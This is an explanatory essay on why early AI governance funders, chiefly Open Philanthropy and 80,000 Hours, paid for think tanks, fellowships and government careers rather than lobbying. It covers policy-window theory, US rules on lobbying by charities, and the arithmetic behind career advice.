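# Building government expertise instead of lobbying in early AI governance strategy

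## What the strategy was and the terms it uses

AI governance is the use of laws, agency rules, company policies and international agreements to decide how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Some people in the field worry mainly that AI systems could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control or by helping someone build a weapon capable of killing millions. Before 2023, most funders and organisations with that worry paid for think tanks, academic centres and fellowships that put informed people in or near government, rather than lobbying for laws. They expected those people to have influence once AI reached the political agenda. This strategy is called capacity-building, which means spending on people, research and institutions so that government is better informed later, without asking for a particular law now.

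In about 2018, ChatGPT was four years away and few members of Congress had given AI any thought. A foundation with ten million dollars for reducing risk from AI could have paid a couple of dozen researchers to learn how the chip trade works, how armies buy software, or how one might test an AI model for dangerous abilities. Or it could have hired lobbyists to ask for a law and campaigners to persuade voters to want one. A graduate picking a first job in Washington faced the same choice about their career.

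Each option has a theory of change, the series of steps by which its backers expect an activity to produce the result they want. Lobbying has few steps: lobbyists ask for a measure and try to gather the votes, and it passes or fails. Building capacity takes more. Someone pays for a person's training, and that person gets a government post or a reputation that leads officials to seek their advice. AI then has to become urgent while the person is still around and has the standing to shape the decision, and the person has to shape it in a way that turns out to help. If any step fails, the funding produces little, and for years an outsider cannot tell whether an early step has failed.

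Much of the money and many of the staff came from effective altruism, a movement that began around 2010 and uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral aims. On this view, a catastrophe that ended humanity would be far worse than its immediate death toll.

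The main funder was Open Philanthropy, which chiefly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the same movement, steered people towards government jobs. The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a research group at Oxford. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that places people in government offices. RAND, which is much older and larger than the others, does research under contract to federal agencies. Other groups preferred to advocate openly. The Future of Life Institute organised the best-known open letter of 2023, and newer groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund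 began lobbying in Washington.

### Policy windows

Capacity-building depends on a claim about timing that is usually attributed to the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he studied why the US federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. He described three "streams" that run side by side, largely independent of each other, rather than a sequence in which politicians spot a problem, the bureaucracy works up the options and somebody picks the best one. Problems compete for attention. Specialists circulate proposals and revise them for years. Politics (elections, the public mood, the balance in Congress) makes decision-makers more or less willing to act. Policy can change a lot when the three streams meet, and the short period in which they do is called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out in *Multiple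 streams analysis* that most windows close before anyone has used them.

If this is right, the proposal has to exist before the attention comes. Attention shifts quickly, while a serious proposal needs years of what Kingdon called softening, in which specialists ask whether it would work, whether it fits their values, what it would cost, and whether the public and elected politicians would accept it. This is why Kingdon describes advocates who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about a month and a half after the attacks of September 2001. That was too little time to develop surveillance law from scratch.

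Drug regulation offers an example from outside AI. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to increase government control over the pharmaceutical industry and lower prescription drug prices lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Then news came from western Europe that thousands of children had been born with deformities because their mothers had taken thalidomide, a recently introduced sleeping drug. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the drug off the American market, and news reports of her role increased public support for stronger regulation, according to *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development*. Congress passed a heavily revised bill in October 1962.

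All three of Kingdon's parts are present here, though neither history uses his terms. A bill was ready, a disaster made its subject urgent, and the public mood gave politicians a motive to act. But Congress dropped most of the provisions on price competition and added a demanding regime of clinical trials, so the senator's preparation got him a law on his subject but only part of what he had wanted. Either side of the 2018 argument could cite the case. Supporters of lobbying could point out that the senator had already pushed the bill openly and failed to pass it, which is roughly what a lobbyist would recommend doing before an opportunity arises. Supporters of building expertise could point to the trained official, already in post, who made the story compelling by seeing a danger that others had missed.

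Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports Thomas Birkland's later finding that whether a disaster opens a window depends on the field, including whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Signé also describes a refinement that splits the window in two. In the "agenda window", a problem and a proposal come together. In the "decision window" that follows, someone has to get the proposal past vetoes and win enough votes from the parties. A funder who has paid only for analysis gets help with the first stage but rather little with the second. Kingdon called the people who make these connections policy entrepreneurs. They may be visible (lobbyists, advocates, interest groups) or hidden (analysts, academics, researchers), so his theory does not favour think tanks over lobbyists.

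Kingdon's terms are also used loosely, and almost any success looks afterwards like a window that someone was ready for. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, examines 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the main chapters on his framework. Only 334 of them explicitly applied the framework. An earlier review it cites found that scholars who use his vocabulary define the terms differently. The claim "we were ready when the window opened" therefore needs evidence in each case.

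### Research, advice, lobbying and public advocacy

Suppose an analyst at a Washington think tank believes that companies should need a licence to train the largest AI models, and a senator has introduced a bill requiring one. She could respond in four ways, and US tax law treats them differently.

She might publish a study, which counts as research even if it ends by calling for licences. Under guidance from the IRS, the US tax agency, the study must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In the agency's example, a report that weighs the costs and benefits of using pesticides may conclude that legislation is urgently needed, but a project that presents only one side's case does not qualify.

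If a Senate committee writes to ask her how licensing would work in practice, her answer is advice. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* explains that tax law exempts technical assistance that a government body has requested. The exemption also covers recommendations if the committee asks for them or if they relate directly to its request.

If she emails the senator's colleagues to urge them to vote for the bill, she is doing what the IRS calls direct lobbying. If she writes a newspaper article to persuade readers to support the bill, that is "grass roots" lobbying. Public advocacy is a broader term for trying to change policy by influencing public opinion, the press or voters. According to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*, a campaign to make people worry about AI in general can stay outside the tax definition of lobbying as long as it doesn't discuss the merits of a specific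 legislative proposal. But Chung (2024) notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for Congress, that articles urging the public to react to general policy positions can count as lobbying even when they name no bill.

These distinctions matter because most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and Congress has limited lobbying by charities since 1934. By default, lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, a term that has never been precisely defined. Since 1976 most charities have been able to choose a numerical limit instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the current scale: 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000, and 5 per cent of everything above that,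 up to a ceiling of $1,000,000. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 of it, or an eighth, on lobbying. One that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling, and its limit doesn't rise if it grows further. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on grass-roots lobbying. The charity pays a 25 per cent tax on any excess, and it may lose its exemption if it persistently overspends. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026), from the law firm Venable, gives the same figures. Chung cites an estimate that under 2 per cent of eligible charities choose the numerical limit.

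Private foundations, which supply much of the money, cannot opt into the scale, and the IRS taxes what they spend on lobbying.

People who want to lobby extensively use a different legal form, the 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, which the IRS allows to lobby as its "sole or primary activity". The main drawback is that donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Many causes have both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, as with the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. Tax law therefore made lobbying more expensive for the early AI governance groups but did not forbid it, so it cannot by itself explain why they lobbied so little.

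For tax purposes, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which the IRS says "does not include actions by executive, judicial, or administrative bodies". Our analyst could therefore press the Commerce Department for a new rule on chip exports as much as she liked without using any of the allowance. Alliance for Justice, which advises charities on these matters, tells them the same. The export controls of October 2022 were an agency rule of this kind.

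A separate statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, does cover contacts about executive decisions such as rules and executive orders. It may require an organisation to register if an employee spends more than 20 per cent of their time on lobbying. But only contacts with "covered" officials count. In the executive branch, according to Political Law Briefing, these are the president and vice-president, White House staff, senior office-holders, generals and admirals, and certain political appointees. Neither law covers a conversation about export rules with an ordinary career official at the Commerce Department.

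### Ways into government

An outsider can enter the executive branch in several ways. One is as a political appointee, whom an administration chooses and who normally leaves when it does. 80,000 Hours counts roughly 4,000 such posts in a workforce of about three million. Appointees set direction, so their posts tend to carry more influence, but they almost always need ties to the party in power. New administrations recruit many appointees from friendly think tanks, and a junior researcher sometimes follows a senior colleague into government.

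Career civil servants stay when presidents change. They write the details of rules and oversee their enforcement. Hiring is slow, and reaching a senior grade takes so long that 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* advises most people against starting in a junior civil-service post.

Placement fellowships avoid some of this. An outside programme, such as Horizon or TechCongress, selects and trains a person, often pays them, and places them in a government office or think tank for a year or two. Agencies can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university, state government or eligible non-profit lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension. The two institutions agree who pays the salary.

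Jobs in Congress are easier to get, and promotion is faster. Members hire their own staff, mostly along party lines, and require few formal credentials. Someone who starts as an intern may hold an influential policy job within two or three years. Committee staff generally have more influence over the text of bills than members' personal staff. Congress also takes fellows.

Advice to people on these paths emphasizes building career capital early and using it when an opportunity arises. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful in later jobs. Some of it is easy to lose. A donation to one party's candidate can shut a person out of appointments under the other, and a White House official must carry out the administration's policy even if they privately disagree with it. 80,000 Hours is itself involved in the strategy, so its guides are good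 evidence of what its supporters recommend but much weaker evidence that the strategy works.

### Dates, and the positions in dispute

For the state measures and the federal attempts to block them, the dates follow 80,000 Hours.

- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes risks from advanced AI a priority.
- 2018: The Centre for the Governance of AI starts work at Oxford.
- 2019: CSET opens at Georgetown.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence publishes its final report.
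- 2022: Horizon begins. In October the Commerce Department issues the chip export controls, and in November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute's letter calls for a pause in March. President Biden signs an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit in November.
- 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill.
- 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order in January. In June Congress considers a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, a form of preemption (a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules). California enacts SB 53 in September, and in December Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
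- Early 2026: New York completes the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models.

People disagree about whether the strategy was a good use of money and careers. Those who built the network say that expertise had to come first, because in 2018 nobody knew what a good AI law would contain and somebody would later need to be competent to write one. Advocates of lobbying and public campaigning answer that laws pass because people push for them, that voters were a neglected ally, and that years of preparation left the lobbying to the companies. A third group doubts that this was innocent preparation. They say a few donors with one view of AI placed like-minded people in and around government, and so gained influence without the disclosure that lobbyists owe. Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions: who brought about the 2022 export controls, whether those controls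 lasted and achieved the strategy's aims, what the trained officials delivered in 2023 and 2024, and what lobbying has achieved since then.

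## The case for building expertise before asking for laws

Tax law allowed the early AI governance groups to do some lobbying, but they did little of it. Their main funder explained why at the time. It expected governments to do a great deal about AI eventually, but it could not yet tell which measures would help and thought some might do real damage.

### The reasoning behind the CSET grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start CSET at Georgetown. Luke Muehlhauser announced the grant the next month in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), and Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning on a grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

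Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept up its pace, people would increasingly ask governments to act. Governments might respond with large funding decisions or with regulation, and either could greatly change the benefits and risks of AI, depending on details that were "difficult to foresee today". Open Philanthropy concluded that policymakers would need good information and advice, and that paying for these was one of the most promising things it could do.

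The case for building expertise first depends on the details of AI laws mattering and on the funder not yet knowing which details are right. A funder that believed it knew would hire lobbyists to get those details into law. Open Philanthropy did not believe it knew, so it paid for people who might work them out nearer the time.

CSET planned to track technology in countries that interested US policymakers, write briefings with "practical policy options", and prepare staff and students for important policy jobs. It could therefore make recommendations to officials, but it would not campaign for a particular bill.

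Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could go wrong. The risks and benefits of advanced AI were so speculative that it might be too early even for useful advice. The new centre also depended heavily on its first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

Open Philanthropy also worried in 2019 that CSET, just by drawing attention to AI as a security issue, might bring on regulation that "could be premature and might be harmful at this time". It suspected that heavy regulation would make things worse, so a successful lobbyist for strict AI laws could have been working against it. The early reluctance to lobby was therefore not a matter of holding back a set of laws until Congress was ready for them.

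The grant page is good evidence of what the funder was willing to say in public, but somewhat weaker evidence of everything it thought. CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, and *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that other staff usually "translated" the internal case for a grant into a public one after decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Still, a funder trying to present its reasons well would be very unlikely to invent a worry that its own grantee might cause harm.

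### Superiority and security

Open Philanthropy relied on Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, for its view of what officials were getting wrong. Danzig wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defence think tank. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, so its agreement with Danzig is not independent support for his view.

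Danzig accepts that the US military has good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Superiority is usually defended as a deterrent, but deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to attack and does not prevent accidents. "Error is as important as malevolence," he said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). Other countries also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its invention, and some of them will spend less on safety. Each American advance therefore leads to more countries having complex and opaque systems, which interact in ways that nobody designed. Danzig expects the national security establishment to lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He sees little and declining benefit in keeping a human "in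 the loop" to approve a machine's decisions.

Danzig's remedies are to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, to design systems whose failures people can recover from, and to work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. The design work should come early, and he points to the insecurity of digital information systems as proof that fixing a technology after everyone depends on it is extremely costly and perhaps impossible.

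This makes informing officials a better strategy than passing laws. Congress can order the Pentagon to build recoverable systems, but someone in the Pentagon has to know what such a system looks like. Open Philanthropy hoped that policymakers would take accidents and arms races seriously before a crisis. Fear of a race between states was one motive among several, and others at CNAS shared it. A commentary from CNAS (2019) warned that the mere perception of a race could prompt countries to rush unsafe systems into use.

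The argument is weakest in assuming that knowledge leads to caution. An official who learns how AI depends on advanced chips may become more careful about accidents or better at pursuing superiority. Danzig gives reasons a well-informed official should choose caution, but critics who think the obstacle is incentives rather than ignorance doubt that many would.

### Expertise as the main product of research

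Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) gave the strategy its most explicit theory. Dafoe led the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Open Philanthropy had funded his research. He proposed a two-stage "asset-decision" model, in which research is valuable if it creates assets that later help a general, a chief executive or a head of state make a very important decision well.

Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from what researchers learn along the way, the standing they acquire, the network they join, and the training and placing of junior people. He calls this the "field building" model. He contrasts it with the "product model", in which the value lies in the written answer to a question, and which he thinks fits work such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what a finished product would be. Under the field building model,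 researchers should still concentrate on writing good papers, because that is how they gain skill and standing.

His main reason is that he distrusts early plans. He predicts that anyone who tries to draft a scheme for international control of AI many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", though they will learn a lot by trying. His example is nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that the world would need to control them. But when governments tried to do so in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, the rules of the new United Nations and the personalities of a few men. A treaty written in 1913 would have been no use, but it helped to have people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer available, because their technical ability made possible the most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal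 Report.

That plan failed, however, and not all the details Dafoe gives support his case. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly stopped the report. He also used his control of the information to convince American leaders, wrongly, that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. Bernard Baruch then distorted the plan and advocated it badly. Dafoe concludes that competent experts need trusted access to people with power. Someone who favoured lobbying could reasonably add that experts also need people who are good at winning support.

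### Uncertainty about which goals would help

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* is his fullest public account of it from 2020. The aim of the grantmaking was to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The difficulty was choosing "intermediate goals", which one could achieve sooner and which would clearly make a good outcome more likely.

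Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for instance, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by shifting development to countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser was just as unsure whether speeding up AI would help, since faster growth might make politics more cooperative but would leave less time to prepare. He called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder did not know whether success would do good or harm.

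A footnote on Open Philanthropy's copy of the post shows how much this matters. In its example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing. Its expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, is 40 units. If the chance of doing nothing drops to 40 per cent and the other 20 per cent becomes a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20. Each dollar then buys half as much expected benefit, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm.

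The funder therefore paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for training and advice to governments, for building the field, and for the few goals it had come to believe in. One of those goals was better ways to gain high assurance that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. Muehlhauser said the funder had no concrete list of such goals because its expectations were still changing too much.

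He took inspiration from a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up. Ash Carter and other experts produced a report on what might happen to Soviet weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after the meeting to draft legislation with the senators' staff. By 2013, the resulting programme had helped dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

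Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can have a very large effect. The foundations did get a great deal from experts who were ready when a crisis came, but those experts took a specific problem to two senators and helped write the law. Anyone who treats the case as a model for AI has to accept that experts must at some point ask lawmakers for something.

Muehlhauser was no more confident the following year. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced colleagues and had found very little agreement, even about whether faster AI progress raised or lowered the risk of catastrophe. When a commenter proposed equipping key decision-makers to choose well, he replied that there was no consensus on making government generally smarter about AI either. Some critics thought it harmful,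 while others only doubted it would be decisive. The lack of consensus is striking because making government smarter about AI was close to the purpose of the CSET grant.

### Betting on a few large successes

Open Philanthropy justified spending so much on something so uncertain by appealing to hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, since a few large successes could make up for the failures. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would support work more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He compared this approach to venture capital and argued that it suits foundations because they don't answer to voters or shareholders.

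Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on either lobbying or training (all the numbers here are invented). The lobbying campaign has a 50 per cent chance of passing a modest law that does 100 units of good, so its expected value is 50. The training programme succeeds only if its graduates stay in the field (50 per cent), reach posts that matter (40 per cent), are there when a major decision is made (50 per cent) and improve that decision (20 per cent). It therefore has a 2 per cent chance of success and otherwise achieves nothing. If success does 5,000 units of good, the expected value of the training is 100, twice that of the lobbying.

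The result depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If graduates improve the decision only 5 per cent of the time, the expected value of the training drops to 25, half that of the lobbying. If they improve it 20 per cent of the time but make it worse by the same amount 10 per cent of the time, the training is worth 50, the same as the lobbying. Nobody in 2019 could have measured any of these figures that precisely.

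Karnofsky supported the general approach with historical cases. One was the conservative legal movement in the United States. Its backers funded long-term goals with no way to predict success and, according to Steven Teles's history of the movement, profoundly changed the legal profession. Of Karnofsky's examples, this is the closest to what Open Philanthropy later did in AI. But we can learn little from famous successes about how many similar bets failed. Wildeford (2016) raised this question that same year in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 for someone to study it.

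Hits-based reasoning alone also does not favour think tanks over lobbyists. A campaign for a major law can likewise be unlikely to succeed but very valuable if it does, and Karnofsky said explicitly that the funder should not avoid controversial positions or adversarial situations. The objection to lobbying was sign uncertainty, the fear that a campaign might win a law that did more harm than good.

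### Five premises and the replies to them

The case as a whole rests on five premises, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

One argument for building expertise first was that nobody knew what laws to ask for. This justifies holding back only if the ignorance covered modest requests as well as sweeping ones, and if waiting would reduce it. The people who admitted the ignorance had every reason to want answers, which is good evidence that it was real. Yet a commenter on Muehlhauser's 2021 post thought some small steps were plainly worth taking, such as making clear who is responsible when the military buys AI software. Waiting did not obviously help, either. According to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, Carrick Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" in 2017 for the work of sorting out a subject whose basic concepts and questions are still poorly defined.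 One reply to him, in *AI policy is important, but we don’t really know where to begin*, asked whether anyone could expect this work ever to stop being a bottleneck. Muehlhauser thought in 2021 that there might be even less consensus than a few years before. In late 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa put 53 possible goals to 229 people they thought knowledgeable, and 107 replied. Their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

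The next premise is that bad early rules persist. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) argued generally that under high uncertainty there is often reason to delay choices that are hard to undo. This supports delaying AI law only if a poor rule is harder to correct than the absence of a rule. In the United States, the vague 1934 limit on lobbying by charities is still in force, while President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted about fifteen months, so the premise is more plausible for statutes than for executive orders. One reply is that inaction can be hard to reverse too. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) spelled out the assumption that one can still act later. That assumption fails if companies have by then built their businesses around having no rules. In *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, klevanoff agreed with Flynn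 that ill-conceived early steps are hard to correct, but still thought it impractical to wait for something close to certainty.

Supporters also feared that asking for laws too soon would damage their credibility. In 2018 a request to regulate AI systems that did not yet exist could have sounded like science fiction, and an official who dismissed it might have ignored the group afterwards. This argument assumes that officials would remember the request for years and blame the whole field for one group's mistake. Muehlhauser advised people to build credibility over many years, and Dafoe counted it among the main assets research produces, but neither gives an example of an AI group that lost its standing by asking early. A separate organisation could also make the request, and a think tank could distance itself if the request went badly. Asking early might even improve a group's reputation,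 if a warning that sounded absurd in 2018 seemed sensible by 2023.

The premise that experts take years to train is much less controversial. It assumes that training takes longer than the warning a crisis gives, and that the trainees stay. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people worldwide shared the funder's longtermist outlook, and few of them had relevant skills, so the shortage was real. But CSET recruited its founding team largely from people who already had careers in intelligence, defence, law and universities, so a funder with enough money could evidently hire a good deal of expertise without training it. More importantly, although slow training is a reason to start early, it doesn't justify holding off on lobbying in the meantime unless there is too little money for both.

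Finally, the case assumed that the decisive window would come later and that people would recognise it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) described much of the field's work in 2020 as preparing for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create lasting institutions. Muehlhauser guessed that if a period of crucial decisions came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. That would leave time for long careers in government. But he added that many of the most important decisions might come earlier, and that it could be hard to know in advance which ones. The reply to Flynn had also warned that in some policy areas the chance to act might last only one to five years.

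The chip export controls and ChatGPT both came in late 2022, before the start of Muehlhauser's range and in the same two months as the survey on what the field should want. No one had said how a funder would know when to stop preparing and start asking for laws. Dafoe came closest, acknowledging in a footnote that written solutions become more valuable as a problem grows clearer and more urgent, but he did not say how clear or urgent it would have to be.

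## The argument for government careers and its arithmetic

Open Philanthropy could pay for expertise, but other people had to spend years acquiring it. In January 2019, the month Open Philanthropy recommended the CSET grant, 80,000 Hours published Niel Bowerman's *Working in US AI policy* (2019). It argued that AI policy might be among the most useful careers open to a thoughtful American, particularly one who could get into a top graduate school. 80,000 Hours revised the article in July 2023, and its current numbers come from that version, except for one important total left over from 2019.

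Bowerman relied heavily on interviews. 80,000 Hours listed the interviewees as three senior US officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers, and researchers at AI companies and universities. Bowerman also thanked Dafoe and Muehlhauser for their comments, and Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The article is therefore good evidence of how the strategy's supporters thought about careers, but it isn't an independent assessment of the strategy.

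### Why general skills came first

Bowerman expected the US government to play a large part in how advanced AI developed, but he couldn't say which office would make the important decisions, or when. Someone who wanted to be in the right office would have to be lucky or predict years ahead which agency would win control. It was safer to become someone whose advice officials would seek whichever office made the decisions.

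The main argument for building career capital is that contacts, credentials and a reputation for good judgement can move with a person from the Pentagon to the Commerce Department. Detailed knowledge of one proposal is worth much less if the proposal never reaches the agenda. Early jobs therefore didn't need to involve AI. Officials told 80,000 Hours that the quickest way up was to find someone rising fast, win their trust and become indispensable to them.

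In another career review, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, 80,000 Hours advised people to spend their first few years learning how government works and meeting people "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". It warned that newcomers could easily make things worse by accident. Muehlhauser had the same worry about grants.

Bowerman gave several reasons to think one official could matter. Elected politicians are generalists, so they rely on specialists both to help set priorities and to carry them out. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees he spoke to could describe a large good effect they had had, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars, though 80,000 Hours could not check these stories. The employees also said they had more often stopped a harmful policy than brought about something remarkable, and it is hard for an outsider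 to see or count the policies they stopped.

The government was also short of people who understood AI. In *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, a 2019 podcast from 80,000 Hours, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that companies usually sent someone who knew policy but relied on colleagues for the technology, and that officials rarely got a coherent technical account of the next four or five years. Years later, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the right-leaning America First Policy Institute, attributed a similar staffing problem partly to slow and rigid hiring rules. If that is right, training more experts is not enough to get them into government, which is one reason the strategy's funders also paid for fellowships that bypass normal hiring.

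A government career had some value even if work on AI policy achieved nothing, because the same person could work on pandemics or on preventing war between great powers. But senior officials must know about many subjects, so a person working towards a senior post would spend most of their time on things other than AI. Partly for that reason, the article recommends that anyone who can get a policy job at a leading AI company choose it over an equally senior one in Washington.

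### Twenty senior people

Bowerman estimated how many people should try government careers by starting from the number of senior posts. He thought at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in policy on advanced AI, so it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people who understood the subject. If a typical entrant has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior role, 200 entrants will on average produce 20 senior people (20 ÷ 0.10 = 200). The number of entrants needed rises to 400 if the chance is 5 per cent and falls to 100 if it is 20 per cent.

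The article does not explain how it reached the 10 per cent figure, and "typical" covers a wide range. 80,000 Hours had estimated elsewhere that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools had a 1 in 12 to 1 in 8 chance of winning a seat in Congress if they tried, and that congressional staffers had perhaps a 1 in 40 chance.

The article comes closest to a derivation when it discusses the Senior Executive Service (SES), the roughly 7,000 posts just below the political appointees. It uses a very simple model, in which only Washington employees are promoted to the SES, to estimate that an average employee will spend 6 per cent of their career there. Since nobody spends a whole career in the SES, more than 6 per cent of employees must reach it at some point.

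That last step is sound, but the 6 per cent is hard to reproduce. The article puts the federal workforce in Washington at 370,000. Dividing 7,000 by 370,000 gives about 1.9 per cent, and adding all 4,000 political appointees only raises it to 3 per cent. The 10 per cent estimate does not depend on the 6 per cent, however. If the people who reach the SES spend a fifth of their careers in it, a 1.9 per cent share means about 9.5 per cent of employees get there.

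A more serious problem is that 10 per cent is the chance of ever holding a senior role, whereas the strategy needs people who hold one when the decision is made. Suppose 200 entrants are spread evenly over the stages of a career and do no better than average. The number in the SES at any moment is 200 multiplied by the average share of a career spent there, which is 12 people if the share is 6 per cent and about 4 if it is 1.9 per cent. Keeping 20 in post would take about 330 entrants at the higher share and over 1,000 at the lower, so 200 looks like the low end. The number needed may well be smaller than these calculations suggest, since 80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average, and people who all started around 2019 would tend to become senior at around the same time.

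It would no longer be difficult to find that many applicants. GovAI's *Head of US Policy*, a job advertisement, reports nearly 20,000 applications a year to a fellowship programme with just over 100 participants. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows similar demand for a smaller scheme. Most applicants will never work in the US government, but the shortage now seems to be of places rather than willing people.

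### How much money an official controls

The article divides the federal discretionary budget by the number of people at each level to show what a senior post might be worth. Discretionary spending is the part that Congress sets each year, unlike programmes such as Social Security, which continue automatically. The article gives the total as $1.2 trillion, but its figures per person are inconsistent with that total.

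| Group | Number of people | Published figure per person | $1.2 trillion divided equally | $1.7 trillion divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees, except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 | $740,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.6 million |
| SES and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million | $142 million |
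| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million | $425 million |

The figures differ because discretionary spending had risen to $1.7 trillion by 2022, according to a footnote, and 80,000 Hours evidently updated the table but not the total in the sentence above it. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a reader would find $300 million a year about as impressive as $425 million.

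80,000 Hours calls the figures "more of an upper bound" on average influence, because each row divides the whole budget again. One row assigns all $1.7 trillion to the appointees, and another splits the same money between them and the SES. In practice, superiors constrain everyone, and managers delegate. 80,000 Hours guessed that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior staff and understates that of senior staff. An underestimate for senior staff doesn't quite fit the description "upper bound", although a few people at the top can control far more than their group's average.

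Even a correct budget figure would not measure what a new official adds, because someone else would otherwise hold the post and probably spend most of the money in the same way. If an official in charge of $142 million does 1 per cent more good with it than their likely replacement would have, the gain is equivalent to $1.42 million a year. Bowerman admitted that he did not know how much better the decisions of someone concerned about the long-term effects of AI would be than those of a typical talented official.

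Very little of the money goes to AI, either. 80,000 Hours gives three examples of federal spending in 2024: about $11 billion on autonomous military applications, $1 billion on supercomputing for AI and $69 million on AI research institutes. Together they come to less than 1 per cent of $1.7 trillion. Most of the 12,000 people in the table's third row have no say over AI spending, and someone can become a senior official in the wrong department without gaining any influence over it.

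The table can also understate an official's influence. Someone who drafts an export rule or negotiates a safety agreement with another country may spend almost nothing and still change a great deal. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that budgets are a poor guide to this kind of power.

### Why most entrants could expect little effect

Bowerman listed the conditions for one person to have an outsized impact. They had to be in the right place at the right time, with the right expertise and the foresight to take the right action. AI also had to have large possible harms or benefits. Getting companies and countries to cooperate had to be possible, but not so easy that others would manage it anyway. And there had to be "critical junctures", moments when a choice sets a course that is hard to change later.

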